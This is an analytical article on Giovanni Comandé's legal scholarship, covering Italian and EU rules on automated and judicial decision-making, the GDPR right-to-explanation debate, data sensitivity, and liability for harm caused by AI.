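Italian courts limited automated decisions before Parliament did. In 2016 the education ministry used an algorithm to handle 210,000 transfer requests from teachers, and it sent thousands of teachers to the wrong places. Chiusi reports that an administrative court in Lazio ruled in 2019 that software may only assist public decisions. The Consiglio di Stato, the highest administrative court, was more open to automation, but only where the decision involves no discretion and people can find out exactly how the rules work.

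Two newer laws deal with judges directly. Under the EU's AI Act of 2024, a system that helps a judge to research and interpret facts and law, or to apply the law to a case, counts as high-risk. *On the horizon*, a newsletter from the law firm Portolano Cavallo, lists the resulting duties, which include detailed documentation, clear information for users, human oversight, and a high level of security and accuracy. The Act does not treat purely administrative tools as high-risk, and gives the anonymisation and pseudonymisation of judgments as examples. Within the Pisa project, anything that suggests an outcome to a judge is therefore high-risk, but the software that removes names is not.

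Under Italy's Law 132 of 2025, only the judge may decide how to interpret and apply the law, how to assess facts and evidence, and which measures to adopt. A platform that finds and compares precedents is compatible with this rule. The laboratory's idea of some automation for simple, repetitive cases is harder to reconcile with it, at least where a court must decide. Until the AI Act is fully in force, testing or using AI in the ordinary courts also requires authorisation from the Ministry of Justice. An agreement between one court and one university, like Genoa's in 2019, would probably no longer be enough.

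### LeADS and the shared projects

Predictive Justice needs people who understand both law and data science, because the work involves deciding what counts as a "proven fact" in a judgment and turning that into labels a program can learn. From 2021 to 2024, Comandé coordinated LeADS (Legality Attentive Data Scientists), a European doctoral network that trained researchers in both fields. It had 15 doctoral researchers and a budget of about €3.8 million from the EU's Marie Skłodowska-Curie programme for research training.

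It is the largest of the recent projects that he led. He had a smaller part in most of the others, although their budgets are often much bigger. SoBigData, for example, is a European research infrastructure for "social mining", the analysis of data people leave behind in daily life. Comandé led one task in its SoBigData++ phase, and Amram led the School's legal unit in a later preparatory phase. The table follows the CV, except for his role in Predictive Justice, which comes from his School profile.

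| Project | Period | Total budget | Partner's share | Comandé's role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive Justice | From 2019 | Not stated | Not stated | Principal investigator |
| LeADS | 2021–2024 | €3.8 million | Not stated | Coordinator |
| SoBigData++ | 2020–2023 | €10.0 million | Not stated | Task leader |
| OPT-HepaC (hepatitis C care in Tuscany) | 2020–2023 | €1.0 million | Not stated | Work package leader |
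| SoBigData.it | 2022–2025 | €25.0 million | €481,500 | None stated |
| AGILE Justice (efficiency of court offices) | 2022–2023 | €8.0 million | €40,000 | None stated |
| BRIEF | 2022–2025 | €24.8 million | €75,000 | None stated |
| Fit4MedRob (medical robotics) | 2023–2027 | €150 million | €6.9 million | None stated |

The totals are a poor measure of the laboratory's own part. In AGILE Justice, the only joint project that deals with courts, the partner's share was 0.5 percent.

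## How did his work on personal data lead to algorithms and AI liability?

Comandé came to data protection as a tort lawyer, interested in who has to prove what when the use of data causes harm. He brought the same interest to his work on algorithms. In 2017 he and Gianclaudio Malgieri argued that people have a right to understand automated decisions about them. Soon afterwards he began writing about who should pay when AI injures someone.

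### From databases to online shops

Italy had no general privacy law when Comandé published his article on automated data processing in 1993. After Parliament passed one in 1996, he wrote commentaries on three of its articles, according to his Sant'Anna School CV. Two dealt with consent, and the third, Article 18, dealt with compensation, which is more relevant to his later work.

Article 18 applied the Civil Code's rule on dangerous activities to data processing. Victims had to show that the processing had harmed them, but not what the organisation had done wrong. The organisation had to pay damages unless it proved that it had taken all suitable measures to prevent the harm. If a hospital leaked patient records, the hospital had to show that its security was adequate, since patients cannot inspect it. The privacy code of 2003, which Comandé had worked on in committee, kept this rule, and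 in 2007 he published a 48-page commentary on it.

Online buyers have a similar problem because they can't inspect the goods or the seller. In response, European law required sellers to disclose more. In a 1999 headline, Comandé wrote that duties to inform the buyer make the relationship "transparent". He published a comparative book on the legal rules of electronic commerce in 2000 and another, with Salvatore Sica, in 2001. From 2002 he chaired a working group on revising the EU's e-commerce directive. His CV lists a 2011 article on the regulation of robots in urban areas, several years before his main work on AI.

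### The dispute over explanation

Disclosure only helps people who can understand it, which is a serious problem when software makes decisions. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. Exceptions apply, for example, where a contract requires the decision or the person has explicitly consented, but the organisation must then at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. Articles 13 to 15 separately entitle people to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

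*European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"* (2016) assumed that this adds up to a right to an explanation. But Article 22 doesn't include an explanation among its safeguards, as *Enslaving the Algorithm* (2018) points out. The word appears only in Recital 71, part of the regulation's preamble, which helps courts interpret the articles but doesn't create duties of its own.

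Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi (2017), in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*, found only a limited "right to be informed". On their reading, an organisation has to describe in general how its system works and what its consequences may be, but it doesn't have to explain a particular decision afterwards.

Malgieri and Comandé (2017), in *Why a Right to Legibility of Automated Decision-Making Exists*, took the opposite side. Their argument has four main steps:

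1. Articles 13 to 15 and Article 22 belong together, so a court shouldn't look for the whole right in one of them.
2. A decision can still count as "solely" automated when a human takes part in name only.
3. Information is "meaningful" only if it makes the system legible, so that the person can understand both how the algorithm works and how the organisation uses it.
4. Trade secrets may limit what the organisation has to disclose, but the law generally favours data protection rights.

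Unlike transparency, legibility depends on the reader. A bank that published its source code would be transparent, but few of its customers would understand the code. Malgieri and Comandé also proposed a "legibility test" that organisations should run on their own systems. They acknowledge the difficulty that a machine-learning system may be unintelligible even to the organisation that uses it.

Selbst and Powles (2017), in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation*, reached a similar conclusion from the GDPR's text alone. They accept that no single provision is labelled a "right to explanation", but they don't think the right is illusory.

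### A refused loan

Suppose a bank's software gives a loan applicant a score of 540, and the bank requires 600. An employee sends out the refusal without looking at the file.

On Wachter and colleagues' reading, the bank has to tell the applicant that it uses automated scoring, which kinds of data count, and that a low score can lead to refusal, but it doesn't have to say why this applicant scored 540. On Malgieri and Comandé's reading, the employee's involvement is nominal, so Article 22 applies and the bank must make the scoring understandable to the applicant. If the employee had really reviewed the file and had the authority to approve the loan, the decision would no longer be solely automated.

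The EU Court of Justice has since moved much closer to Malgieri and Comandé's view. In the 2023 SCHUFA case, it held that a credit agency's score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. A lender therefore can't always avoid Article 22 by having an employee sign the decision letter.

In February 2025 the Court decided case C-203/22, about an Austrian customer who was denied a mobile phone contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit check. It held that people can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. The explanation has to be concise and intelligible, so a complex formula isn't enough. Telling people how far different data would have changed the result may be enough. In the loan example, the bank could say that the applicant would have reached 600 without a missed payment last year. Loredan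 (2026), in *The Legal Architecture of Explainability by Design*, writes that the judgment "arguably confirmed" a right to explanation.

The Court held that a company that wants to withhold information as a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the trade secret against the person's right of access. National law can't automatically exclude access when a trade secret is at stake. This is more precise than the general preference for data protection that Malgieri and Comandé described, but it also tends to favour data protection.

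Many scholars doubt the right's effect because many automated decisions fall outside the GDPR's rules, according to *Discrimination, intelligence artificielle et decisions algorithmiques* (2025). Article 86 of the AI Act partly fills this gap. It covers decisions based on the output of most kinds of high-risk AI, including credit scoring, even if a human makes the final decision. People can ask for a clear explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision if it has a legal or similarly significant effect on them and they consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide this right.

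### What ordinary data reveal

The GDPR gives health data extra protection, but a company can often infer someone's health from data that look harmless. *Sensitive-by-distance* (Malgieri and Comandé, 2017) proposed judging such data by two variables. Intrinsic sensitiveness is fixed, so a diagnosis is always sensitive. Computational distance measures how hard it is to infer health information from the data, and it changes over time. It depends on the technology and other data available, the legal limits on combining data, and the particular company's money and staff.

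A small app developer can learn little from a list of someone's daily step counts, for instance. An insurer that also has pharmacy purchases and a team of data scientists might infer heart disease from the same list. The data are more sensitive in the insurer's hands because it can more easily derive health information from them.

This describes the problem well but would be awkward to apply as a legal rule. A company would have to assess its own analytical ability to know its duties, and the answer could change when it bought another database. The Court of Justice has extended protection without measuring distance, holding in 2024 that online orders for pharmacy-only medicines are health data even when the customer needs no prescription. Malgieri and Comandé relied on existing remedies, such as the rights to access one's data, to receive information about the logic of automated decisions,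 and to take one's data elsewhere.

### Groups and correlations

A company may not need to know who someone is to treat them differently. In *Regulating algorithms regulation?* (2017), Comandé described a "classifying society", in which companies address people because their data fit a model. Data protection law mainly protects identifiable people, so this classification might bypass it. He argued that the law should regulate anonymity as well as identity. He also proposed giving people some property-like protection for the data they generate, comparable to companies' trade-secret protection, and building ethical principles into the algorithms.

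Classification can easily lead to discrimination. A well-known American algorithm was less likely to refer black patients to special care programmes than equally ill white patients. It used past spending on a patient as a measure of need, and the health system had spent less on black patients. Finding the discrimination required comparing the two groups, because a legible explanation could have told an individual patient only that low past spending had lowered their score, which sounds neutral.

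Property rights over data wouldn't have helped these patients much either. A patient could refuse to share their data, but the algorithm would still treat everyone else as before. Comandé's proposal to build principles into the system is better suited to this kind of harm, provided someone tests the results for each group.

*The Rotting Meat Error* (2018) deals with correlation in data mining. The title appears to allude to Aristotle's belief that some animals arise from decaying matter. Maggots do regularly appear on rotting meat, so the correlation is real, but when Francesco Redi covered some jars of meat in 1668, he found maggots only where flies could get in.

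The old theory that rotting meat turns into maggots predicted them correctly until someone covered the jar. Patterns found by data mining can fail in the same way when conditions change. If people who shop at night default more often, a lender can use this to predict defaults, but the prediction may fail once nurses on night shifts start to apply. Those nurses would also have a fair complaint, because shopping at night doesn't make anyone less likely to repay.

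### Who pays when AI causes harm?

Comandé published on AI liability once in 2018 and twice in 2019. All three titles pair liability, the duty to pay for harm, with accountability, the duty to justify and document one's choices. The best known is the chapter *Multilayered (Accountable) Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (Comandé, 2019). The GDPR already makes organisations accountable for personal data by requiring them to be able to show that they comply. The records they keep for this purpose could also help a court decide who is liable in AI cases.

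Suppose a hospital uses AI to read lung scans. The software marks a scan as clear, the doctor agrees, and a tumour goes untreated for a year. Botero Arcila (2023), in *AI Liability in Europe*, asks whether the developer, the organisation that bought the system or the professional supervising it should pay in cases like this. Under current Italian and EU law, each could be liable on a different basis:

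- The doctor may be liable in tort, but the patient generally has to prove negligence.
- The hospital may be liable under its contract with the patient, including for its staff's mistakes. Once the patient has shown that the treatment caused the harm, the hospital has to prove that it wasn't at fault.
- The developer may be liable if the software was a defective product.

Records affect all three claims. Suppose the developer's tests showed that the software missed 5% of tumours overall but 20% of small ones, and the developer didn't tell its customers. Those tests are good evidence against the developer. If it did warn them, and the hospital kept using the software for small tumours without a second reading, the case against the hospital is stronger. If the doctor saw the tumour but dismissed it because the software had marked the scan as clear, the usage log may show that.

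This is close to the rule that Comandé had analysed in Italian privacy law. The patient can't inspect the software or the hospital's security, so it makes sense to ask the people who built and used the software for evidence.

There are good objections. Documentation costs money, which is harder on small developers, and extensive records don't make a system safe. A missing log also doesn't prove that the system caused the injury, but the law still needs a rule on what a court may infer from it.

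The patient may also have to sue three parties without knowing which one is responsible. The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (2025), a study for its legal affairs committee, recommends holding one operator strictly liable for a high-risk system, which means that the victim doesn't have to prove fault. This is simpler for the patient, and the operator could still claim money back from the developer or the hospital. Layers and records would matter in that claim, so the two approaches are partly compatible.

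### The two directives

The EU considered two laws on these problems and adopted only one, Directive 2024/2853. It extends product liability to software, as Rödl & Partner's *Product liability and AI in Italy* explains. The directive applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, so older products generally remain under the previous rules.

Under the new directive, the victim must prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not fault. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if it refuses. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can also presume the defect or the causal link if the victim shows that it is likely. In the hospital example, this helps the patient against the developer but doesn't change the rules on the doctor's negligence.

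The other law, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped with fault-based claims, including those against organisations that use AI. Van den Hoven, Pozzi and colleagues write in *The European Approach to Artificial Intelligence across Geo-political Models of Digital Governance* that the proposal would have made operators of high-risk AI disclose information. In some cases, courts would also have presumed that the defendant's fault caused the system's harmful output. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

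The adopted directive therefore covers only part of what a layered approach needs. It eases claims against manufacturers but leaves claims against users mostly to national law. It covers injury, property damage and loss of data, but not a wrongly refused loan, for which the applicant would have to seek compensation under the GDPR or national law.

### From ethics to legal duties

In 2019 an expert group set up by the European Commission published ethics guidelines for "trustworthy AI", which was supposed to be lawful, ethical and robust. The guidelines largely left out the legal part. In a piece carried by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, one of the 52 experts called them a compromise he was "not proud" of and used the term "ethics washing", which means adopting ethical language to avoid binding rules. He also objected that only people, not machines, can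 be trustworthy.

Comandé's 2020 article, *Unfolding the Legal Component of Trustworthy AI*, addresses the legal component that the guidelines left aside. Its subtitle calls this "a must to avoid Ethics Washing". This fits his work on liability, because a company can abandon an ethical promise with few consequences, while an injured person can enforce a legal duty. Binding rules don't rule out ethics washing, however, since a company can also comply only on paper.

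He was one of ten authors of the 2024 paper by van den Hoven and colleagues, which compares how Europe, the United States, Russia and China govern AI. It describes the American approach as corporate control, the Russian and Chinese approaches as state control, and the European approach as protecting individuals. He and his co-authors thought that the drafts of the AI Act and the AI Liability Directive together would strike an appropriate balance between benefits and risks, and they expected both to become law in 2023. Europe adopted the AI Act in 2024 but never adopted the liability directive.

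The paper is more favourable to Europe than its evidence supports. It argues that strong regulation is the best route to innovation and gives an example from SoBigData++, which funded the work. One research project can show that innovation is possible under strict rules, but not that it does better under them than elsewhere. The paper does list drawbacks, including slow lawmaking and a shortage of European technology companies.

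Comandé returned to legibility in *How should an explanation be?* (Bringas Colmenarejo, State and Comandé, 2025), which distinguishes an explanation from a justification. An explanation tells a loan applicant how the system reached its decision, while a justification shows that the decision was lawful and fair. A bank could explain that it had refused someone because of their ethnic origin, and the refusal would still be illegal.

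The paper sets out five technical and five legal qualities that a good explanation needs, and connects them in three stages. The developer first works out what information the law requires and why, then chooses and tests a technical method, and finally checks the result against the law. If the explanation falls short, the process starts over.

One of the technical qualities is fidelity, which measures how often an explanation matches the system it describes. Many explanations come from a simpler model that imitates the real one. If the simpler model gives the same answer in 92 of 100 cases, its fidelity is 0.92. In the other eight cases its answer differs, so its explanation can't be right. A more faithful model is usually more complicated, and the applicant may not understand it. Malgieri and Comandé had already described this trade-off between detail and understanding in 2017.

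Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues also warn of "fair-washing", in which a company offers an explanation that makes its system look fairer than it is. An applicant who receives a clear, plausible reason cannot easily detect this, and a regulator or court would need access to the system itself to do so.

They are less convincing on Article 4 of the AI Act, which they read as a general duty to make AI understandable, even to the people it affects. The article requires organisations to ensure that their staff, and others who operate AI on their behalf, know enough about it. Organisations must also consider the people on whom they will use the system, but the article doesn't clearly give those people a right to be taught anything. Article 86 and the GDPR are much more useful for the loan applicant.
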